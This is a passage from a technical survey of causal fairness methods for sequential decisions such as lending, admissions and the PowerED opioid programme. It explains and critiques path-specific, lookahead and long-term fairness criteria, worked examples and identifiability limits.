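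To do the matching, the analyst estimates percentiles, typically from the 1st to the 99th, for each combination of group, score and decision. As before, the analyst works forward from the first round, and a standard learning algorithm then finds a rule. Each variable in the state usually needs its own percentile models, which can take a lot of computation if there are many variables.

In simulations where noise was not additive, Zhang and colleagues found that their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. The additive method was less fair, and its results varied widely. When the noise was additive, the two methods performed similarly. Using fewer percentile levels made their method less accurate. In one environment, unfairness was 0.085 with nine levels and 0.044 with 99.

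### The PowerED opioid study

Both papers apply their methods to PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a learning algorithm chose one of three options for each patient: an automated call of less than five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The aim was to reduce opioid misuse while saving the counsellors' time. The data cover 207 patients who received this version of the programme.

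In both analyses, the state consists of each patient's weekly pain score and a score for how much pain interferes with daily life. The reward is seven minus a weekly self-reported score for risky use of opioid medication. Ethnicity is a concern partly because, according to research cited in both papers, Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An algorithm that relied on reported pain could therefore underestimate their need for a counsellor, even without knowing their ethnicity.

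PowerED's records avoid hidden confounding of the calls' effects, because the algorithm chose each call using only information that the study recorded.

Wang and colleagues compared a rule that used all the data, a rule that left out the sensitive attribute, and their additive method. Zhang and colleagues repeated these comparisons and added percentile matching. The table gives the unfairness of each rule, averaged over repeated runs:

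| Attribute | All data, 2025 | Attribute left out, 2025 | Additive method, 2025 | All data, 2026 | Attribute left out, 2026 | Additive method, 2026 | Percentile matching, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ethnicity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

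In the 2026 analysis, the rule that used all the data would have chosen a different call in 46% of cases if the patient's ethnicity had been different. Simply leaving out ethnicity reduced this to 17%, and percentile matching reduced it to 10%. For sex, unfairness was lower when the attribute was left out (0.06) than with percentile matching (0.09). Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with reported pain in these data, so that errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweigh any benefit from using them.

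The small differences are unstable. For ethnicity, the additive method did better than leaving out the attribute in the first analysis but not in the second, although the patients were the same. The figure for age with all the data fell from 0.59 to 0.35. Repeating an analysis with different random seeds shows how much the results depend on chance in the computation, but it adds no new patients. In the 2025 analysis, each run set aside only a fifth of the data, or about 41 patients, to measure the results.

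The unfairness scores also depend on estimates, because nobody observed these patients as members of another group. Wang and colleagues generated the missing outcomes from a model fitted to the data. Zhang and colleagues used their own percentile method to estimate the counterfactuals for the score, and they acknowledge that the score is only as accurate as those estimates. This could favour their method in the comparison, since an error in the percentile models would affect both the rule and the test of its fairness.

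Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem in a further experiment by fitting a model to the PowerED data and using it to simulate patients, whose counterfactuals they could calculate exactly. Percentile matching was again fairer than leaving out the attribute for education (0.109 against 0.168) and age (0.113 against 0.155), but the results for ethnicity and sex reversed. For ethnicity, leaving out the attribute was slightly fairer than percentile matching (0.083 against 0.091), and a simpler method that adjusts each round separately was fairer still (0.053). For sex, percentile matching was now fairer (0.099 against 0.118). The simulated patients may differ from the real ones, so this does not prove that the original result for ethnicity (0.10 against 0.17) was wrong, but it makes that result weak evidence that percentile matching would give Hispanic patients fairer access to counsellors.

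Fairness appeared to have little effect on reward in either analysis. In the 2026 results for ethnicity, the estimated total reward was 57.26 with all the data, 57.36 without ethnicity and 57.26 with percentile matching, with standard deviations around 0.7. But choosing calls at random, which is perfectly fair by this measure, achieved 56.92. In the 2025 analysis, the additive method's advantage over random choice for ethnicity was 0.39, which is only about 0.04 points a week on the risk scale because that analysis discounts rewards by 10% a week. If the choice of call makes so little measurable difference, almost any fairness constraint will appear to have little effect on reward.

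Neither method limits the total number of calls with counsellors, even though the programme was meant partly to save counsellors' time. Zhang and colleagues leave such limits to future work. With a fixed number of hours, giving one patient a longer call could prevent another from getting one, so the decision for each patient would depend on the others.

### When equal decisions lead to unequal outcomes

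A counterfactually fair decision can still have unequal consequences. If the lender in the two-round example refuses the applicant regardless of her group, her next score is 47 in group 0 and 59 in group 1. If it approves her in both cases, the scores are 57 and 69, so the gap is 12 points either way.

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a criterion for the later outcome instead of the decision. Let Y′(a) be a person's outcome in group a after she has received a prediction or decision and responded to it. Lookahead counterfactual fairness requires

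P(Y′(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(a) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every group a′. The lender in the example cannot satisfy this criterion. Even if it approves the applicant in group 0 and would refuse her in group 1, her scores are 57 and 59. That is much closer than 12 points, but the lender achieves it only by treating her differently according to her group.

The paper motivates the criterion with an applicant who would repay a loan in one world and default on it in the other. A counterfactually fair lender makes the same decision in both worlds, but if it approves the loan, her credit score is damaged only in the world where she defaults.

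Zuo and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose a person's response changes her noise terms in a way that depends only on their current values and the prediction she receives. Under a counterfactually fair predictor, both are the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so her new noise terms are also the same. But if group membership affects the outcome directly or through her features, the same noise terms can still produce different outcomes.

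The theorem as printed goes further and says that the later outcomes must differ whenever the original ones do. That is too strong without an extra condition. If Y = A × U, for example, and everyone responds by moving U to zero, the later outcomes are zero in every group. The weaker conclusion, that equal predictions can leave outcomes unequal, needs only one example, which the paper provides:

X = U₁
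Y = X + U₂ + A

Here A is −1 or 1. The predictor Ŷ = U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair because it uses only noise terms. People respond by changing their noise terms to raise their prediction, and in this case each term rises by 1.

A person with U₁ = 0.5, U₂ = 0.2 and A = −1 has a prediction of 0.7, and the prediction would be the same if A were 1. Her outcome is currently −0.3, and it would be 1.7 if A were 1. After the response, both outcomes rise by 2, to 1.7 and 3.7. She is better off, but the gap between her two possible outcomes is still 2.

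To close the gap, Zuo and colleagues design a predictor that gives people a stronger incentive to improve if they would have done better in the other group. It includes the square of the person's counterfactual outcome, Y̌, multiplied by a constant that depends on the causal model and on how strongly people respond. In the example, the constant is 1/4, and one such predictor is

Ŷ = U₁ + U₂ + Y̌²/4

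With A = −1, the person has Y̌ = 1.7, and raising either noise term by a small amount raises her prediction by 1 + 1.7/2 = 1.85 times as much. She therefore raises each noise term by 1.85, and her outcome becomes −0.3 + 3.7 = 3.4. With A = 1, she has Y̌ = −0.3, raises each noise term by 0.85 and reaches 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. The new outcomes are equal, but her prediction is about 1.42 with A = −1 and 0.72 with A = 1. It is higher with A = −1 even though her current outcome is worse there. A bank that priced loans using such predictions would give her better terms in the group where she was a greater risk.

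Requiring exact equality may greatly reduce accuracy, so the paper also defines a relaxed version that only requires the gap between the two outcomes to shrink. In the example, with the constant halved to 1/8, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.

The experiments compare the new predictor with an unconstrained predictor and a counterfactually fair one. On 1,000 simulated people, whose original outcomes ranged from 0 to 3.73, the other two predictors each left an average gap of 1.296, while the new predictor reduced it to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.064, compared with 0.036 for the unconstrained predictor and 0.520 for the counterfactually fair one. It was much more accurate than the counterfactually fair predictor because it could use the counterfactual outcome, which carries information about the actual outcome.

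The second experiment used 21,791 records of American law students to predict first-year grades, with sex as the sensitive attribute:

| Predictor | Mean squared error | Average gap in later grades |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, gap halved | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, gap closed | 0.529 | 0.000 |

The original gap was already tiny on a grade scale from −4 to 4. Zuo and colleagues also had to calculate the later grades, because the records do not show how any student responded to a prediction. They assumed that students increase their knowledge in proportion to its effect on their prediction. The gap of zero confirms that the method works when this response model is correct, but it is not evidence that real students respond this way.

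That response model is restrictive. People must know how a change in each underlying trait affects their prediction. They must all respond with the same strength, and the designer must know that strength. The changes must be real improvements in knowledge or ability, not just changes in recorded features. The paper proves that the gap closes completely for linear causal models, and it proves the relaxed version only for certain nonlinear ones. The predictor is also designed for a single response, which changes people's noise terms and outcomes.

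Most importantly for lending, the training method assumes that people respond to how the prediction varies with their traits and that the decision itself has no separate effect. Two applicants could face the same incentives to improve even if only one received a loan. The method therefore does not cover the paper's motivating example, in which a borrower's credit score falls because she received a loan and could not repay it.

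## Separating the routes by which group membership affects later decisions

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of group membership on a decision, including influences that many people consider legitimate. For example, graduate programmes at Berkeley rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) argues that an effect of sex through the choice of department is not unfair, and that a fair decision need only be free of effects along unfair routes. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen routes in the graph.

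### Direct and indirect effects

Let A be an applicant's sex (0 for women, 1 for men), M the department and T the admission decision. The graph has a direct route A → T and an indirect route A → M → T. Let T(a, M(a′)) be the decision a person would receive if the direct arrow carried the value a while the department was the one they would have chosen under a′. The two effects are

Direct: E[T(1, M(0))] − E[T(0, M(0))]
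Indirect: E[T(1, M(1))] − E[T(1, M(0))]

and they add up to the total effect of A on T. Here are some invented figures for a university with two departments:

| | Easier department | Harder department |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men applying there | 80% | 20% |
| Share of women applying there | 30% | 70% |
| Admission rate for men | 65% | 25% |
| Admission rate for women | 60% | 20% |

The university admits 57% of men and 32% of women. If women kept their choices of department but each department treated them as it treats men, the university would admit 37% of women. The direct effect is therefore 5 percentage points and the indirect effect 20. A university that accepts the choice of department as legitimate has to remove only the direct effect. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects may want to address the indirect effect too. The calculation needs only ordinary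 admission records, provided that no hidden confounder affects any two of gender, choice of department and admission.

Researchers first applied this idea to one-off decisions. Nabi and colleagues summarise a method that Nabi and Shpitser proposed in 2018. It looks for a "fair world", which is the probability distribution closest to the observed one among those where the unfair effects are zero. To predict an outcome for a new person, the method averages over the variables that carry unfair influence, so it loses the information they contain about that person. Chiappa and Gillam correct the variables instead. They follow the usual counterfactual procedure, but set A to a baseline value only on the unfair arrows. If an unfair route had lowered someone's test score by 10 points, they would add the 10 points back and use the corrected score.

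Nabi and colleagues extended the 2018 approach to sequences of decisions. Their example is a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker to a family. Nabi and colleagues consider a direct effect of race on that decision impermissible, but would perhaps permit an effect through behaviour that predicts abuse. They would also forbid race from affecting whether the authorities later separate a child from the family, either directly or through the hotline's decision.

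### Three ways out of A

In the Fair-MDP, every route from A begins with an arrow into the starting state, a decision or a later state. In lending, the first arrow represents history, such as family wealth that raised a person's score before the lender met them. The second represents a lender that treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. The third represents everything else that treats the groups differently afterwards, such as employers who pay one group less, so that its members' scores rise more slowly. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the same three sources of inequality: the past, the decisions and the environment.

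An analyst can measure each part by changing A on one kind of arrow at a time. Take the applicant from the two-round example, whose noise terms are 5 and 3, and the same equations:

X₀ = 50 + 10A + U₀
X₁ = 0.8X₀ + 10T₀ + 4A + U₁

Suppose now that the lender approves members of group 0 with scores of at least 60 and members of group 1 with scores of at least 50. Her starting and final scores are the same as before, 55 and 47 in group 0 and 65 and 69 in group 1, so the total effect is 22 points. The division of those 22 points depends on which arrow the analyst changes first:

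| | Starting state | Decision | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state changed first | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Decision changed first | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Either a higher starting score or the more lenient threshold would have been enough to get her the loan, so whichever comes first gets credit for the loan's 10 points. One solution is to average the credit over every possible order, which gives 13, 5 and 4. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, use it to divide up the accuracy that a predictor loses when a designer closes several routes at once.

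We also cannot tell from the first arrow who could have prevented a disparity. In the earlier example with a threshold of 600, the whole final gap of 100 points began with the arrow into the starting scores, but the groups started only 40 points apart, and the lender's rule added the other 60. With a threshold of 560, the lender would have refused only one person, a member of group 0 who started at 540, and the final gap would have been 70.

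The effects of a decision can also be mistaken for traits of the people it was made about. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, point out that a lender decides a loan's amount, duration and interest rate as well as whether to approve it. If one group pays higher rates and defaults more often as a result, those defaults will look like evidence of risk in the next round of lending. The paper therefore measures how often a borrower's repayment outcome would have changed if the lender had offered the terms it would have offered a member of the other group.

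### Long-term and short-term fairness as two sets of routes

*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) uses path-specific effects to define fairness over many rounds. It first sorts a person's features into two classes, somewhat confusingly named "irrelevant" and "relevant". Irrelevant features are legitimate grounds for a decision, and only outside factors change them. All other features are relevant, either because a decision-maker should not rely on them or because past decisions may have changed them.

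Long-term unfairness is the effect of A on the decision in a distant round, along routes that pass through relevant attributes and past decisions but avoid irrelevant attributes. Short-term unfairness is the effect of A on the decision in each round, along the direct arrow and any route through features that the lender must not use even indirectly.

For the rest of the method, Hu and Zhang use a simple graph in which every feature is relevant and A has no arrow into later states. With two rounds of lending, and group 1 as the advantaged group, the first half of the long-term measure is

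Σ P(x₀ | A=1) π(t₀ | x₀, A=0) P(x₁ | x₀, t₀) π(T₁=1 | x₁, A=0)

where π(t | x, a) is the probability that the rule makes decision t. The starting scores come from group 1, but the lender makes every decision as if the person belonged to group 0. The second half is the same sum with P(x₀ | A=0), and the difference between them is the long-term unfairness. Because both halves use the same decision rule, the difference shows only how the unequal start carries through to the later decision.

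Suppose that 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 start with high scores. In group 0, the lender approves 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers. After a loan, 90% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers have a high score in the next round, while a refusal leaves the score unchanged. The formula gives second-round approval rates of 60.8% and 46.4%, so long-term unfairness is 14.4 percentage points.

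If the lender also favours group 1 by approving 10 percentage points more of its members at each score, short-term unfairness is 10 points. The actual approval rates in the second round are then 71.5% for group 1 and 46.4% for the other group. The two measures account for 24.4 points of this gap of about 25.1 points. The rest arises because favouritism in the first round gave group 1 extra loans, which raised its later scores. Neither measure includes this effect, though a lender that eliminated short-term unfairness in every round would also eliminate it.

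### Training a rule that changes its own data

Hu and Zhang choose a rule by minimising a weighted sum of prediction errors, long-term unfairness and short-term unfairness. Long-term unfairness depends on people's scores in later rounds, which depend on the rule. Hu and Zhang therefore use repeated risk minimisation, which trains a rule on the historical data, simulates the population that rule would produce, trains a new rule on that population, and repeats until the rule stops changing.

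The resulting rule suits the population it creates, but it is not guaranteed to be the best possible rule. Hu and Zhang prove that the procedure converges if people's features respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. This condition becomes stricter with more rounds, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to meet in practice. In their experiments, however, the procedure converged when the response was reasonably small.

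They tested the method on 5,000 simulated borrowers over five rounds. The table shows results for the first and fifth rounds, where accuracy is the share of decisions that matched whether the applicant would repay:

| Rule | Accuracy | Short-term unfairness | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.912 → 0.917 | 0.152 → 0.174 | 0.058 → 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 0.735 → 0.725 | 0.212 → 0.232 | 0.180 → 0.481 |
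| Equal opportunity | 0.829 → 0.814 | 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.080 → 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.801 → 0.692 | 0.012 → 0.002 | 0.040 → 0.002 |

The new method almost eliminated both kinds of unfairness by the fifth round, but made wrong decisions for 31% of applicants, compared with 8% for the unconstrained rule. A second experiment started from real credit-card records from Taiwan and simulated three further rounds. By the fourth round, long-term unfairness was 0.003 with the new method and 0.433 without a constraint, but accuracy was lower with the new method, at 0.687 compared with 0.816.

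Hu and Zhang conclude that static fairness criteria may harm fairness in the long run, but their experiments are weak evidence for this. On the Taiwanese data, demographic parity and equal opportunity both ended with less long-term unfairness than the unconstrained rule (0.397 and 0.295). The simulated population in the first experiment also drifts whatever the lender does. In every round, members of one group gain 1.0 on the financial status scale and members of the other gain 0.2, which alone moves the groups 3.2 apart after four updates. This drift amounts to an arrow from A to later states that the paper's graph omits, and it may explain much of the growth in unfairness under the three ordinary rules.

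The drift may also help explain the falling accuracy. If the groups' finances keep diverging and the lender must not use A directly, it can equalise approvals only by giving less weight to finances, which also predict repayment.

### Using one route to cancel another

In *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) include the missing arrow from A to later states. They also define fairness in terms of a later state instead of a later decision, so a rule is fair in the long term if the two groups have the same distribution of features after many rounds. They measure the difference with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move in feature space to match the other group's distribution.

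If this distance is small, any smooth rule that ignores A will have similar approval rates in the two groups. For example, if one extra point on the score never changes the probability of approval by more than 1 percentage point, and the distance between the groups is 5 points, their approval rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

Some routes from A to the later state pass through the lender's decisions and others do not. A lender can change only the effect that passes through its decisions, so to equalise the groups it has to make that effect cancel the effect of the other routes. This conflicts with the requirement that the lender ignore A.

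The two-round equations show how severe the conflict can be. If the lender makes the same decisions in both groups, their average scores are 12 points apart after one round. Even if it lends to everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1, a 2-point gap remains. It could then close the gap in the next round by setting group 0's approval rate 56 percentage points above group 1's. A lender that ignored group membership could get the gap below 12 points only by approving some low scorers ahead of people with higher scores.

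Soon after the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, Hu and colleagues asked how far an institution can reduce disparities while limiting its use of the sensitive attribute. Their method balances long-term fairness, accuracy and the direct effect of A, using weights that the user sets. They do not determine when equality is achievable under a limit on the use of A.

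The method also removes the need to know the equations. It first trains a model of the old decision rule, then trains a neural network structured like the causal graph to generate realistic sequences of features. Finally, it replaces the old rule with a new one and trains the new rule on the generated data. In experiments with 10,000 people and ten rounds, it was about as fair as the 2022 method or fairer, even though Hu and colleagues gave the older method the true equations. The unconstrained rule and the rules with static constraints were more accurate, but their unfairness did not clearly decline. However, the same generator produced both the training and test data, so any mistake it made about how people respond to decisions would have affected both.

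### Comparing what each group gains

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang measure how much people's qualifications improve under a lender's policy. They call a policy fair if it has "qualification gain parity", meaning that the expected total gain is the same in both groups. Equal gains preserve an existing gap. If groups with average scores of 620 and 580 both gain 30 points, they remain 40 points apart. To account for the initial gap, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary earlier round in which both groups have the same distribution, so the gap becomes part of the gains.

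They divide each group's gain into three parts with the help of two policies that no lender would actually use. The first, π₀, refuses everyone. Under the second, π′, people's scores change as they do under the real policy π, but the analyst counts the gain in each round as if the lender had refused the loan. If V is the expected total gain under a policy, then

V(π) = [V(π) − V(π′)] + [V(π′) − V(π₀)] + V(π₀)

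The first bracket is the direct impact of the loans, and the second is their delayed impact, which comes from moving people into states where they gain more or less. The last term is the gain that would occur if the lender made no loans.

As an invented example, suppose that scores in group 1 grow by 10% a round without a loan, and that a loan adds a further 20 points. A member who starts at 100 and gets two loans goes to 130 and then 163, a gain of 63. Without loans, the scores would be 110 and 121, a gain of 21. Under π′, the analyst counts 10% of 100 and 10% of 130, which makes 23. The direct impact is therefore 40 and the delayed impact 2. A member of group 0 starts at 80, has growth of 5% and gets a loan only in the first round:

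| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of loans | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Delayed impact of loans | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain without any loans | 21 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| Total gain | 63 | 29.2 | 33.8 |

Lear and Zhang call the differences in the last column the direct, indirect and spurious policy effects. These terms describe routes from the lender's policy to people's gains, not routes from A to a decision. "Spurious" means only that the lender did not cause the difference, which could still result from discrimination by employers or other lenders. The printed formulas for the direct and indirect effects mistakenly subtract group 1's gain under π′ where they should subtract group 0's. Taken literally, they would make the direct effect equal the entire disparity.

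### Benefit fairness

The direct policy effect is connected to another criterion, benefit fairness, which Lear and Zhang credit to a 2023 paper by Plečko and Bareinboim. The benefit of a loan is the expected gain with the loan minus the expected gain without it. Benefit fairness requires that people who would benefit equally have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. For example, in the 2018 lending model, a loan to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying raises the expected score by 18.75 points, so under benefit fairness all such applicants should have the same chance of a loan.

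In each round, the direct impact of lending on a group is the average, over its members, of the probability of a loan times the benefit. If the benefits have the same distribution in both groups throughout the process, benefit fairness makes the direct policy effect zero. If the distributions differ, a disparity can remain. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 would gain 18.75 points from a loan, nobody else would benefit, and the bank lends to exactly those who would benefit. The policy satisfies benefit fairness, but the average direct gain in that round is 11.25 points in group 1 and 5.625 in group 0.

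Lear and Zhang tested two new algorithms in three versions of a simulated lending environment. One algorithm penalises unequal gains, and the other also penalises violations of benefit fairness. Both produced smaller disparities in gains than three existing algorithms, which is expected because only the new ones were designed to reduce them. The first was fairly competitive on profit, but adding the benefit-fairness penalty tended to reduce it. The added penalty also made gains more equal in one version of the environment, but made little difference to them in the other two. Training reduced the direct policy effect much more than the indirect one.

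These results depend on how the analyst measures a gain. Lear and Zhang use the difference between the cubes of the new and old scores, reasoning that progress is harder at higher levels. With this measure, moving one person from 8 to 9 counts as much as moving 31 people from 1 to 2. If the disadvantaged group mostly has low scores, its members would need many more upward steps to reach parity than under a measure that counted every step equally.

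### Fair dynamics and compensation

Deng and colleagues propose a criterion for the environment instead of the lender. "Dynamics fairness" holds if A has no direct arrow into the next state or the reward. An analyst can look for violations by comparing people from different groups who have the same state and received the same decision:

Σ (E[Xₖ₊₁ | A=1, x, t] − E[Xₖ₊₁ | A=0, x, t]) P(x, t | A=0)

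In the two-round example, this direct effect is the 4 points that membership of group 1 adds to the next score. If there is no hidden confounding, any nonzero value indicates a violation, but a value of zero does not prove that the environment is fair. For example, if group 1 gained 4 points more than group 0 at high scores and 4 fewer at low scores, the differences could cancel out.

Deng and colleagues use the criterion to decide when a policy should treat groups differently. They argue that if the environment favours one group, equal long-term well-being requires compensating the other, and that if the environment is fair, different treatment should be minimised. But when the groups start out unequal, treating them the same can widen the gap even in a fair environment. In the threshold example, the gap grew from 40 points to 100 although the dynamics were fair and the lender ignored A.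 Their algorithm allows for this by requiring the same decisions for both groups only once the groups' states are nearly equal.

They tested it on a simulated agency that sends staff to deal with incidents such as rat infestations in two communities. Across 64 combinations of settings, the estimated direct effects were close to zero when the environment was fair and grew as the environment became more biased. In a biased environment, the algorithm earned slightly less reward than one that ignored fairness, but it considerably reduced the gap in well-being.

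### Who decides which routes are fair?

A causal graph can show that sex affects admission through the choice of department, but not whether that effect is acceptable. Nabi and colleagues say that deciding which routes are impermissible generally needs input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. Majumdar and colleagues note that a direct effect of a sensitive attribute may be acceptable in medicine, where it can help a doctor choose a treatment, but undesirable in lending.

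American employment law sometimes lets an employer use a feature that is correlated with a protected attribute, provided the business needs it and no less discriminatory practice would serve equally well. Plečko and Bareinboim try to make this test measurable by calculating how much accuracy a predictor loses when a designer closes each route, and how much the disparity between groups shrinks. An employer could then see that closing one route removes most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, while closing another sacrifices a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in disparity. The calculation does not determine how much accuracy an employer should have to give up.

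Hu and Zhang's definition of an irrelevant attribute partly solves the problem for systems with feedback, because under it an institution may not excuse a disparity by pointing to a feature that its own decisions have shaped. In lending, this rules out the credit score and probably most other financial features as justifications. But anything that happens outside the system counts as external, so a bank could treat the effects of other banks' discrimination as legitimate, even if each of those banks did the same.

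Choosing routes may also be the wrong approach in some cases. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) describes an employer that wants to avoid hiring people who will take parental leave, and guesses who they are from age and sex. The protected attribute is future parental leave, which does not cause anything in a job application, so the graph has no route from it to the decision. Every hiring rule based on the application, including one designed to screen out people who will take leave, therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness.

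Jørgensen and colleagues would change the employer's objective instead. In their example, the employer would maximise hours adjusted for parental leave rather than hours worked, so it would gain nothing from predicting leave. More generally, they ask whether knowing the protected attribute would help the employer if it already knew certain "essential features", such as the quality of a person's future work. They acknowledge that choosing the essential features still requires ethical judgement, much like choosing fair routes.

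### Fair policies that every stakeholder would reject

Even if everyone agreed on the routes, a fairness constraint might lead to bad results. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college with a limited number of places. Its decision-makers value an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0]

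The decision-makers may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it is not negative. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that the college could adopt another policy, offering no more places, that all of these decision-makers would strictly prefer. The result includes counterfactual fairness as a special case and also covers two criteria that concern the effects of decisions. A similar result holds for equalised odds, a non-causal criterion, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions.

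The proof starts from the fact that any undominated policy ranks the applicants within each group and admits everyone above some threshold. With two groups, there are two thresholds. Given one threshold, the number of places determines the other, so requiring fairness among one class of applicants, such as those from poor neighbourhoods, fixes both. The policy must also be fair among a second class, such as applicants from rich neighbourhoods, but with both thresholds already fixed, it could meet that requirement only by coincidence.

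"Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to saying that a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly one half. The theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative is, and the improvement could be tiny for some distributions.

It can also be large. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, regardless of preparation or race. A second theorem explains why. Fairness requires that the chance for the kind of applicant most likely to be admitted equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum. So if changing an applicant's race could have led to any test score, everyone in the other group must have that maximum chance, and by the same reasoning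 so must everyone else.

The lottery result fails if changing a person's race would shift their score by a fixed amount c, because the college can then use thresholds that differ by c. The counterfactually fair lending rule described earlier does this, with first-round thresholds of 60 for group 1 and 50 for group 0. The first theorem does not apply to such cases either, because it assumes that a person's actual value to the college does not exactly determine the value they would have in the other group. Additive noise and percentile matching both make a person's score in one group an exact function of their score in the other, so neither theorem applies to methods based on them. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such an exact relationship the exception in practice, since they expect race to affect test scores in complex ways that vary between people.

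Plečko and Bareinboim cite the first theorem without disputing it, and treat the loss as a tradeoff to be measured for each route. Another possible reply is that the theorem leaves out some stakeholders. All its decision-makers judge a policy by whom it admits, but a person who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision through a biased test might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it. The theorem does not show that this person is mistaken, though it does undermine the argument that a college should adopt such a constraint because it benefits the disadvantaged group.

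Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and choose the policy with the best expected results, including any preference for diversity in the objective. Predicting those results would still require causal reasoning. In the Fair-MDP, a lender could use the g-formula to estimate each group's average final score under a new rule, without classifying any route as fair or unfair. The lender would still have to decide how much weight to give a point gained by one group relative to a point gained by the other.

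## Why data and a graph often cannot answer a counterfactual question

The g-formula cannot answer every question about a lender. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of the gap between two groups came about through the lender's decisions. When decisions are repeated, the causal graph and the records often do not determine a single answer, even if the graph is correct and the records are unlimited. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the pattern in a graph that causes this problem.

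### The recanting witness

One example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researcher can switch off the painkiller route at its first arrow, from AZT to headaches. The analysis then needs only one value of each variable per patient.

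The antibiotic route is harder to remove. To work out which antibiotics a patient would have taken without AZT, the researcher needs to know whether the patient would have had pneumonia without AZT. But pneumonia also affects survival directly, and along that route it must have the value it takes with AZT. Answering the question therefore requires two values of pneumonia for the same patient. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness" because one route uses its value with the drug and another uses its value without it.

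A variable R is a recanting witness for a path-specific effect of A on Y if a route from A to R continues to Y along at least one chosen path and at least one excluded path. This shape is called the kite graph, with A → R as its tail. Avin and colleagues proved that if there is a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment do not determine the effect. If there is none and the noise terms are independent, experiments do determine it. They also showed that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving A.

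Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, apply the same condition to fairness. To train a predictor with no effect along certain unfair routes, a designer must first be able to measure that effect. In their models, this is possible only if there is no recanting witness.

### Feedback creates a witness in every round

In the Fair-MDP, each state Xₖ affects the next state directly, and also through the decision:

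Xₖ → Xₖ₊₁
Xₖ → Tₖ → Xₖ₊₁

A low credit score, for example, can make next year's score low both because old debts are still on file and because the lender refuses a loan. If an auditor counts the effect of group membership through the refusal but excludes the effect through the old debts, this year's score is a recanting witness. Both routes exist in every round of any system in which people's states persist and also influence decisions.

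Questions that divide A's effect by its first arrow avoid this problem. The three ways out of A (into the starting state, the decisions and the later states) are divisions of this kind. For one round of lending, let a, b and c be the values of A on the arrows into the starting score, the decision and the next score. If the noise terms are independent, the average next score is

Σ P(x₀ | A=a) π(t₀ | x₀, A=b) E[X₁ | x₀, t₀, A=c]

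where the sum runs over all values of x₀ and t₀, and π is the lender's rule. Each factor uses its own value of A, but the formula needs only one starting score per person. The long-term unfairness measure that Hu and Zhang calculate in their simple graph also passes the test, because it changes A only on the arrow into the starting score.

Data and a graph may be enough to answer one counterfactual question but not another that sounds almost the same. In the child-welfare example, suppose a family's behaviour influences both the hotline's decision and a later decision to remove the child. An analyst can isolate the effect that begins with race directly influencing the hotline's decision. But if the analyst also includes the route from race through behaviour to the hotline's decision, while treating the direct route from behaviour to the later decision as permissible, behaviour becomes a recanting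 witness and the combined effect can't be isolated.

### An effect whose sign is unknown

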